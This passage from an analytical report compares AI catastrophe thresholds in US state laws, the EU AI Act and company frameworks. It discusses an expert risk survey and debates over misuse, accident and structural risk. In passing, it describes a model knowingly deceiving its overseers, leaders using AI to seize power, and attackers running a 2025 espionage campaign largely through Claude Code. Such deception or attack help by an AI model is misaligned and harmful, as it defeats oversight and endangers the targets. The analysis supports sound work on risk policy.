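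Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same figure of more than 50 people and the same material contribution test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" by the reach of the most capable general-purpose models and by their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It does not set a minimum number of casualties.

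AI companies have used much larger numbers than the American states. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI used nearly the same figures for "severe harm" in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a higher death toll in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked experts about catastrophes that would kill more than a million people or cost at least $100 billion.

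| Text | Harm that counts | Part the AI must play |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Materially contributes, through one of three kinds of conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Materially contributes |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No figure; significant impact on the EU market | Risk comes from the model's high-impact capabilities |
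| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Makes possible a harm that was not feasible before |
| Anthropic, first version | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Directly causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened |
| Saeri and colleagues, top level | More than a million deaths, $100 billion or more, or comparable harm to rights, democracy or privacy | Harm results from one of 24 AI risks |

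The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. California's triggers duties to publish and report, which are a relatively light burden for a large developer, so legislators could set a low number. Anthropic's policy governed whether the company could keep building larger models, and a company that had to stop whenever an accident could cause 50 casualties might never build anything.

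Nobody can count deaths before they happen, so developers have to apply these figures indirectly. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company therefore starts from 50 casualties, works out which capabilities might cause them, and tests for those. Two companies could do this honestly and reach different thresholds, because the law leaves each to work out which capabilities might cause that many casualties.

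SB 53 also has a much lower threshold for reporting. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, that is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days. The threshold can be this low because an injury that has already happened is easier to verify than a risk.

Kasirzadeh objects that companies choose their numbers without rigorous justification. A developer could try to avoid strict rules by arguing for a higher fatality threshold, which would place its model in a lower risk class. She recommends that international working groups justify the figures and decide how often to review them. The objection also applies to the state laws. SB 53's findings give no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion, and an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer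 Protection Committee. The law requires a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer, but not of the casualty figure.

### Deaths, money and rights

Most thresholds specify a number of deaths or an amount of money, which implies an exchange rate between the two. California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies $20 million for each death or serious injury. Anthropic's first policy, read as 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, implies $100 million for each death. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used implies $100,000.

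The ratio of dollars to deaths affects which harms qualify, although none of these texts presents it as the price of a life. On the scale from Saeri and colleagues, a financial harm reaches the top level far more easily than a lethal one. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, while a chemical attack that killed 900,000 people would count only as "severe" if judged by deaths alone. Under Anthropic's ratio, a lethal harm qualifies more easily than a financial one, so an attack that does only financial damage must be very expensive to count.

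The state laws give a serious injury the same weight as a death. SB 53 doesn't define "serious", which could matter in a case with 30 deaths and several dozen broken bones.

Discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to elections don't fit into a count of deaths or dollars. Saeri and colleagues gave each its own set of examples, adapted from earlier scales of AI harm. For unequal treatment, the levels rise from noticeable bias, through widespread or institutionalised discrimination, to global systemic oppression. The biased hiring chatbot receives a rating on such a scale, and a high one if most employers use it. But it doesn't meet California's threshold, however many applicants it marks down, because a lost interview is neither an injury nor damage to property.

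With a broader scale, nobody can check whether the different harms placed at one level are equally severe. Saeri and colleagues rated "authoritarian lock-in" as equal to a million deaths, but concede that it may be closer to 100 million. That imprecision is acceptable in a research survey, but a court would struggle to apply such a scale.

### One incident or a running total

In an invented example, one company's chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and a fault in its medical advice kills 12 of them each week (one in 100 million), or about 624 a year. Another company's model creates a 0.1% chance each year that somebody will use its help to start a pandemic that kills a million people. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths a year.

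The two products are similarly dangerous by that measure, but most thresholds treat them very differently.

| Threshold | Chatbot fault | Pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties in a single incident (California, New York) | Excluded | Included, if a 0.1% chance is "material" |
| Thousands of deaths directly caused by the model (Anthropic, first version) | Excluded, unless deaths over several years count together | Large enough, but a person releases the virus |
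| More than a million deaths (Saeri and colleagues) | Excluded; the total would take about 1,600 years | On the boundary |
| More than 50 actual deaths in a year | Included | Excluded until the pandemic happens |
| More than 50 expected deaths a year | Included | Included |
| More than 800 expected deaths a year | Excluded | Included |

Whether the state laws exclude the chatbot depends partly on what counts as an "incident". If each death is a separate incident, the fault never comes near the threshold. A lawyer for the victims might argue that one faulty release is one incident, in which case the total passes 50 in the fifth week. An earlier draft of SB 53 left more room for this argument. It covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted law refers only to a single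 incident.

Even if the argument succeeded, the chatbot's harm would probably still not count, because bad medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct. For the same reason, a fault that killed 60 people in one afternoon through the same advice would not count.

There is a practical case for the single-incident rule. If the chatbot's users die at about the world's average rate, well over 150,000 of them die each week from all causes. Twelve extra deaths scattered across dozens of countries would not show up in that total, and no investigator could prove most of them. A single disaster has a date and a place, so a regulator can find out what happened. The rule also protects developers from being held liable on the basis of a statistical estimate that other experts may reject.

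But under the rule, a harm that is spread thinly enough never counts, however large its total. This is a practical problem for products with a billion users. Kasirzadeh raises a related problem with rules that assess one model at a time. Several models could each stay below the catastrophic threshold but exceed it together, either because an attacker combines them or because their effects accumulate across an economy.

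One difficulty with a running total is deciding whether to subtract lives saved. The invented chatbot may also persuade some users to see a doctor in time. If it saves 30 people a week and kills 12, the net count is 18 lives saved a week, while the gross count is 12 deaths a week, or 624 a year. Medicines regulators accept some deaths from side effects when a drug does more good than harm, which supports using the net count to decide whether to allow a product. The gross count is better for deciding whether the fault deserves research, because the 12 deaths are avoidable and fixing the fault would not remove the benefits.

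### Actual harm or expected harm

The pandemic model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a million deaths, and a threshold based on actual deaths would not apply to it until after they occurred. Laws meant to prevent disasters therefore have to refer to risk, as California's SB 53 does with the words "foreseeable and material". The law gives no probability for "material", so a developer who estimates the chance at 0.1% a year cannot be sure whether it covers this risk.

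The IAPS definition needs two numbers for the same reason, one for "large-scale" and one for "unlikely". The chatbot fault is likely, so the chatbot clearly fails the definition if cumulative deaths count toward "large-scale". If they don't count, it passes despite a fault that kills hundreds of people a year.

A funder can use expected deaths to judge both products by the same rule and compare them, but the result depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. The pandemic model is worse only if its yearly chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,600, so lowering the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would shift the priority from the pandemic to the chatbot. Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened, whereas the chatbot's death rate could in principle be estimated from data.

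Counting expected deaths also gives a million deaths at once the same weight as a million spread over centuries, which many people would reject. A sudden loss of a million people would overwhelm hospitals and could bring down governments, causing further deaths that the multiplication omits. A funder who agrees can give extra weight to very large events, but should write down how much, because a large enough weight will decide every comparison in advance in favor of those events.

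### How much of the harm belongs to the AI

The phrase "directly caused" in Anthropic's first policy required a close connection between the model and the disaster. Kasirzadeh criticises it for leaving out cases in which AI plays a pivotal but less visible part, such as AI-enhanced cyber weapons that lead to infrastructure failures across several countries. The American states chose "materially contribute", which is easier to satisfy. Once a contribution is material, the whole harm counts. If a model helps a chemist with one difficult step and the resulting attack kills 60 people, all 60 deaths count.

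SB 53 accounts in one respect for what would have happened without the model. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A chatbot that repeats a library book therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, even if the chatbot is far more convenient to use than the book.

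To estimate how much harm AI adds, researchers have to compare the expected harm with and without it. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill a million people, and its yearly chance is 0.1% without AI and 0.15% with it. The AI then adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, or 500 expected deaths a year. But if the pandemic happened and the AI had materially contributed, all million deaths would count.

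One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues raised the same problem with a medical example. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert wondered whether the deaths, perhaps dozens to hundreds a year, should be compared with the likely alternative, an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance might not cover. If the alternative is no test at all, the biased formula may look less harmful than it does from the death count alone. The case resembles the chatbot fault, but the victims are scattered and the calculation responsible is hard to see.

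### Whether anyone can undo the damage

Price argued for taking catastrophic risks seriously partly because people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster they don't survive. A casualty figure captures this only roughly. Engineers can correct the chatbot fault once they find it, so if they find it after ten weeks, the total is 120 deaths. By contrast, a released virus keeps spreading even if its makers want to stop it.

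SB 53's definition doesn't depend on whether a harm can be reversed. A billion-dollar theft seems to count the same as the permanent destruction of a billion dollars' worth of property, even if the police recover everything within a month. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only risks whose effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. That excludes slow harms that people have time to correct, though it relies on people noticing them and acting. Saeri and colleagues used reversibility only for environmental damage, which they ranked from minor and reversible to global ecological collapse.

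Reversibility helps in deciding between two harms of similar size, and a funder could reasonably prefer the pandemic project to the chatbot project for this reason alone. It works less well as a condition for counting a harm at all, because the 12 deaths each week are permanent even if the company later repairs the fault.

### Which risks experts expect to become catastrophic

The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought that risks other than weapons and runaway AI could also meet a threshold of a million deaths.

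The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. They came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The 24 risks came from a classification built from 74 earlier frameworks. The experts rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, except in a question about their overall concerns.

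For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The estimates covered the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

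The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
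| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%. Three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. The other two were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

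No risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. The welfare of AI systems also received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these as a judgement that the subject is unimportant, because their scale did not cover harm to AI systems.

Concentrated power, inequality and environmental damage are usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, but here they rank alongside biological weapons. Misalignment, the central concern of much safety research, fell to 9% with mitigations, below all three. The results were similar when all the experts chose their three greatest worries from the full list, with 26.8% including weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% concentration of power and 22.1% disinformation and influence. A size threshold therefore does not reliably separate safety research from ethics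 research. A definition based on large-scale risk that leaves out inequality does so mainly through the causes it lists.

Discrimination fits the usual division better, at least by the estimates of one expert on the subject, who pointed to AI in hiring, credit, insurance, health care and criminal justice. The expert put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and nothing on catastrophe. Another expected unintentional bias in AI decisions to cost more than $2 billion a year. That is more than twice California's monetary threshold, but the single-incident rule would exclude it because the harm would come from a huge number of separate decisions.

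### How far to trust the estimates

A 21% chance of catastrophe within five years is an extraordinary claim, partly explained by a scale that counts $100 billion in losses or a global loss of privacy as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths. During testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some existing risks already do more damage than that each year. A 12% chance that AI's energy use and hardware will devastate a continent by 2030 is hard to believe, but a 12% chance of $100 billion in environmental costs is much more plausible. The published averages don't separate these outcomes, so it is a mistake to cite them as probabilities of mass death.

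The choice of experts probably pushed the numbers up too. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the subjects they had spent their careers on. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, so its high ranking is based on a small group's ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy.

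Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This agreement is weak support for their results, because the forecasting question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, a far lower death threshold than the one on their own scale.

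The individual probabilities are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are likely to occur together, and some overlap by definition. For example, an AI that helps make a biological weapon counts as both a dangerous capabilities risk and a weapons risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be far below 85%, but it can't be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

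No risk scored below 5%, which is another reason for caution. It is not obvious how toxic content or the devaluation of human creativity would reach this scale's top level by 2030. The response format may partly explain these scores, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes often put a few in every box. A few points from each expert are enough to produce an average of 5%.

The ranking of the risks is somewhat more reliable than the percentages, but only in separating broad groups of risks. The five risks with the highest average severity score between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals for their catastrophe estimates overlap. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close the experts are to the truth. The results give a funder good reason to consider concentration of power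 alongside weapons, but a three-percentage-point difference is not a good reason to prefer one to the other.

### Choosing a number

A legislature has the best reason to copy the 50-person, single-incident rule, because companies must already comply with it and courts can apply it. To catch harms like the chatbot fault, it could add a separate duty to investigate and report when the estimated deaths from a product exceed a set number over 12 months. That duty should be lighter than the duties for catastrophic risk, because the estimate will often be uncertain and the fault may be easy to fix.

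A range of expected deaths per year is more informative to a funder than any cut-off, provided the range is wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows about rare events. The range might be 10 to 10,000 for a project on the pandemic model and 400 to 900 for one on the chatbot. The width of the pandemic range is a reason to look harder at that project, and perhaps to pay for better estimates first. Harms to rights need a separate assessment, because converting them into deaths would only obscure the moral judgement involved.

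A minimum number of casualties is of little use in a survey of research papers, because abstracts almost never give casualty figures. A paper on making models refuse dangerous requests may apply to one poisoning or to an epidemic. It works better to list examples of harms that are large enough, state whether scattered deaths are added together, and have two people sort the same sample of papers to see whether they agree.

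## Which causes count: misuse, accident and risks that fit neither

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought concentrated power was almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. Whether research on concentrated power counts as AI safety therefore depends more on which causes a definition includes than on how large a harm must be. The IAPS definition includes only misuse and accident.

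### Sorting cases by intention

The distinction between misuse and accident depends on whether anyone intended the harm. That one fact is usually enough to classify a case, which helps anyone sorting thousands of papers.

Intention also matters because misuse and accidents call for different remedies. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that analysts who worried about misuse, such as forged videos or drones that carry explosives, discussed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful systems away from unethical users. Those who worried about accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings, wanted algorithms that engineers could interpret and that could handle unfamiliar conditions. Preventing accidents does not prevent misuse, since making a drone more reliable would not stop a terrorist from using it and might even help the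 terrorist.

Most of the dispute over the categories of misuse and accident is about two situations that don't clearly fit either, although together the categories seem to cover all harm, intended or not. In the first, an AI system works exactly as it should, but people do harm in response to it. In the second, a developer foresees a harm and doesn't want it, but goes ahead anyway.

### Harm from AI that works as intended

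Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who studied the politics of AI, objected that the categories of misuse and accident cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. They compared AI to the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or breaking down.

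Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after a surprise attack. AI could help one state process enough sensor data to track another's missiles and submarines. The other state would then fear losing its weapons in a first strike, so in a crisis it would be under pressure to escalate early, even if its aims were purely defensive. A war could start this way without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that neither misuse nor accident describes this scenario, though they do not claim it is likely.

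Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in cyber conflict. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will have more reason to break into one another's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Seven years later, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still considered it uncertain which side would benefit more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention economic harms. If AI gives large companies an advantage that grows with their size, it may produce monopolies even if every product works as promised.

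They propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment affects decisions about AI. The misuse and accident perspectives each focus on one agent, such as a criminal or an engineer, whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm. The structural perspective starts from situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

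The remedies are also collective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the discussion, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where rival states jointly limited a technology's effects. The IAPS survey would exclude work on such remedies, for example a treaty on tracking submarines, because it addresses neither misuse nor accident and is not technical research.

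### Commercial pressure and the Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second use of the structural perspective is less of a challenge to the division between misuse and accident. It concerns the Uber crash in Tempe, which Raji and Dobbe traced partly to poor supervision. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

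The crash was still an accident despite these pressures, so a definition that covers accidents covers it. The pressures do matter for the remedy. Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that reducing the risk also requires regulation and legal liability, which change a company's incentives to take chances.

The nuclear example and the Uber crash are therefore different problems. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) reports a distinction by Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI between AI risks with structural causes, such as the crash, and risks that AI helps to cause but that are not really AI risks, such as the nuclear war. Anyone who adds "structural risk" to a definition should say which they mean. Including structural causes of accidents adds new kinds of research, such as work on company incentives, but no new harms, whereas including wars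 and monopolies adds both.

### Is a known side effect an accident?

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 research agenda on existential safety with Andrew Critch, wanted people to stop dividing AI extinction risk into accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that both words misdescribe how AI might cause human extinction. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the disaster, and so excuses the people who built the system. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger instead expects somewhat selfish people to accept a chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks most of the risk of extinction from AI is structural in this sense, like climate change.

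Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame, and nobody took the word "accident" in its title to mean that no one was at fault. Rohin Shah made the same point about the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger accepted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but still thought "structural" was often more accurate. He worried that without the term, people would conclude that developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

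Rob Bensinger objected that "accident" sounds minor, since the same word covers breaking a plate and destroying a universe. He also opposed replacing it with "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for somebody else.

Byrnes defended the distinction on more practical grounds. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that someone malicious will order it to, so people who fear a system that nobody can control need a short way to say that they mean something else. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He also asked Bensinger whether people "intend" only the outcomes they seek, or also those they can predict. The distinction between misuse and accident does not settle this. Criminal law has several grades between intention and bad luck, including recklessness and negligence. Another commenter,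 Seb Farquhar, read Krueger as saying that much of the danger falls within those intermediate grades.

Much of this is an argument about connotations, but it has a practical effect on definitions. When the invented chatbot's faulty medical advice starts killing 12 people a week, nobody knows about the fault, so the deaths are accidents. Then the company finds the fault and decides that fixing it would cost too much. If a known side effect is not an accident, the deaths stop being accidents that day. They aren't misuse either, because the company doesn't want anyone to die. A definition limited to misuse and accidents would therefore no longer cover the fault, just when the company became more culpable. The simplest solution is to define an accident as any harm that nobody intended, even if somebody foresaw it.

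This repair would not satisfy Krueger, whose main objection is to treating the two categories as the only ones. Byrnes came to agree that extinction risks can fall outside both. He imagined a war in which both countries' generals tell their AI systems to win, and the fighting between the systems kills everyone. Neither system disobeyed, and Byrnes did not want to say that either side had misused its system. Krueger added that it would be odd to say the designers intended the result. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, since the generals had asked for victory without saying what must survive it.

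A commenter called zeshen defended a more modest use of the categories with an example about guns. Better safety procedures may prevent an actor from firing a real gun that he mistook for a prop, while school shootings call for legislation and security, and deaths in war call for better international relations. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, and that he could not recall any writing in which the framing had helped. But zeshen's point holds even if AI is unlike guns, because it requires only that different causes have different remedies. Krueger assumes this too when he proposes looking at incentives.

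### Kilian's account of structural risk

Kilian (June 2024, revised May 2025) offers a fuller theory. He defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society, including feedback loops, incentives and imbalances of power. He sorts these risks by what comes first.

In some cases a social condition comes first and makes an AI hazard more likely. A company may release a model before testing it thoroughly because its rivals are close behind. Kilian also includes the custom of publishing models openly, because hostile states and criminals then get new models at the same time as everyone else. In other cases the AI system comes first and changes society, as when recommendation algorithms lead users towards more extreme content.

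His last category is the feedback loop. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips, and Kilian says the restrictions created a black market and sped up China's own chip production. Each government's response gave the other a new reason to hurry. No single decision was an accident, and each government could describe its own decisions as defensive.

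This explains more about how risks develop than the division into misuse and accident does, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular risk is structural. Kilian lists the use of AI to design a biological weapon as a case where the AI system comes first, but it is also a textbook example of misuse. He admits that the classification is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and he cites researchers, including Krueger, who think that most AI risks are inherently structural. If they are right, adding structural risk to a definition removes nearly all of its limits on which causes count.

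The evidence is also uneven. Kilian says it is "widely believed" that social media contributed to the results of the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, which is weaker than showing that it did. He proposes studying these dynamics through simulations and scenario exercises, so for now the theory mainly helps researchers decide what to examine.

### Longer lists of causes

Shah was later first author of a Google DeepMind paper that divides the causes differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers only harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity", and groups them into four areas by the kind of remedy they need.

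- Misuse: a user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
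- Structural risks: the harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

Unlike the pair, this list splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the same distinction, and its example of an accident is Mariner 1, a spacecraft lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. The split is useful because the remedies can conflict. Shah and colleagues recommend making AI systems more capable as one protection against mistakes, but greater capability would make a misaligned system more dangerous. Against misalignment, they recommend limiting the system's access and monitoring it closely, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust.

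The paper then excludes two of the four areas. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. It leaves out structural risks because they often need individual solutions and new institutions that a developer cannot create alone. Dafoe, who had helped introduce the structural perspective six years earlier, co-wrote the paper. Excluding structural risks for this reason is reasonable in a paper about what a company's engineers should do, but the same reason would be a poor one for a government, because creating institutions is part of its job.

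Bengio and colleagues, writing for governments, divided AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control, which Shah and colleagues put in separate categories. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of very capable AI across society and the economy, and the report covers two, effects on jobs and on human autonomy. These risks can arise without misuse or malfunction, as when a writer loses work to a chatbot that is working properly and that nobody has misused.

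"Systemic" has another meaning in the EU AI Act: large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would pose a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify the same danger as malicious use. Copying the word from one document into a definition based on the other will change what the definition covers.

The table applies the pair and the two longer lists to six cases.

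| Case | Misuse and accident | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs a model to attack a power company | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A model knowingly gives its overseers wrong answers | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| An AI overloads a power line that needs maintenance | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction |
| AI surveillance makes a state fear a nuclear first strike | Neither | Structural | No clear place |
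| People gradually hand their decisions to AI | Neither, on most readings | Structural | Systemic, in part |
| A developer's leaders use its AI to seize power | Misuse | No clear place | Malicious use, but not among the topics covered |

### Losing influence gradually

Suppose ministries and companies hand one decision after another to AI systems because each change saves money. After thirty years, officials still sign the documents but no longer understand them well enough to refuse. Every system has worked as its makers promised, and nobody planned the result.

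Kilian describes how this could happen among intelligence analysts, who have far more data than they can read. An AI system would select which patterns deserve attention, the analysts' reports on those patterns would become part of its later input, and people would ask a narrower range of questions. In time it might be unclear whether the government or the system was setting priorities. Kilian proposes this mechanism but has no measurements of it. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. This evidence is about individuals, so it makes Kilian's mechanism more plausible but doesn't show that an institution would lose control of its decisions.

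The case fits neither misuse nor accident well. It is an accident in the sense that nobody intended the outcome, but no particular system did the harm, and investigators could not trace it to a particular day. It fits Shah and colleagues' test for structural risk much better. A ministry that refused to take part might fall behind the others, so changing one organisation's behaviour would not prevent the outcome. Bengio and colleagues cover part of the case under human autonomy. Their chapter on loss of control concerns AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, whereas here people consent to every step.

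Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers the case however its cause is classified, provided that losing influence is a harm. Some people might welcome a government that made better decisions with less human involvement. A harm-based definition therefore avoids the dispute over causes, but its users must still decide what counts as harm.

### Insiders who seize power

In another case, the leaders of an AI company train a model to help them take over a government. The harm is deliberate, so the ordinary meaning of misuse covers it, and so does the IAPS definition if the harm is large enough.

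Shah and colleagues' list has no clear place for this case. They define misuse as use against the developer's intent, but here the developer causes the harm. The model is not misaligned with its developer, since it does what the company's leaders want, and it has made no mistake. The case also fails their test for structural risk, because different behaviour by the leaders would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive, so the gap does not contradict their account. But a government that adopted the list as its definition would overlook the people with the most access to the technology.

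An employee who did the same thing secretly, against the company's wishes, would count as a misuser. The company could limit that employee's access and monitor their use of the model. These measures would probably not restrain the company's own leaders, who could switch them off, so outside auditors or laws would be needed. A definition that includes misuse should therefore say whether developers can be misusers.

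In his replies to Krueger, Bensinger considered a related case, in which someone tries to become a dictator but cannot control his AI. Bensinger counts the result as an accident because the man's wishes made no difference to what happened. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to know why the system failed, but a prosecutor would care more about what the man was trying to do.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

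Safety engineers use "accident" in yet another way. *Unsafe at any AUC* follows system safety, a discipline that starts by naming the losses a system must avoid and works back to the conditions that could cause them. An accident is an event in which such a loss occurs, even if the event was foreseeable or someone was to blame.

In this view, accidents arise from the whole system in use, and many happen even though every part works as intended. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Similarly, the health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions,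 so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that this measure would hide it.

This makes "accident" a much wider term. It covers the Uber crash together with the commercial pressure behind it, and biased decisions as well as explosions, if the engineers have listed them as losses. It may even cover a criminal's attack, since the system's design allowed the attack to succeed. But if "accident" covers all of that, dividing risks into misuse and accident no longer sorts them. This is not a problem for the approach in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which rejects the search for a single root cause and looks for several conditions that contributed together. An investigator will usually learn more that way, but it doesn't help someone who has to put 5,000 abstracts into categories, since most abstracts could go into all of them.

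System safety has its own weakness when people intend harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* advises investigators to generally assume that the people who run a system are acting in good faith. That is a good rule for plane crash inquiries, where investigators are tempted to blame the pilot, but it would mislead people investigating insiders who were trying to seize power.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends the organisational argument, using three technological disasters to argue that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice. They could complete every safety process, including model evaluations and attacks by their own testers, and still drift, because the pressures that cause drift also affect those processes. This suggests a different remedy from Krueger's forecast of reckless and negligent deployment, since punishing negligence will not help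 if nobody is negligent. Three disasters can show that such drift happens, but estimating the risk from AI companies would also require knowing how often organisations under similar pressure avoid disaster, which these cases cannot show.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its Claude Code tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

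The cause counts as misuse on every list because people chose the targets, wanted the result and acted against the developer's intent. Anthropic's response also fits this category, since it banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its methods of detecting malicious use. A structural account would add that rivalry between states gave the attackers their motive. That would not change the classification, but it would help explain why another such campaign is likely.

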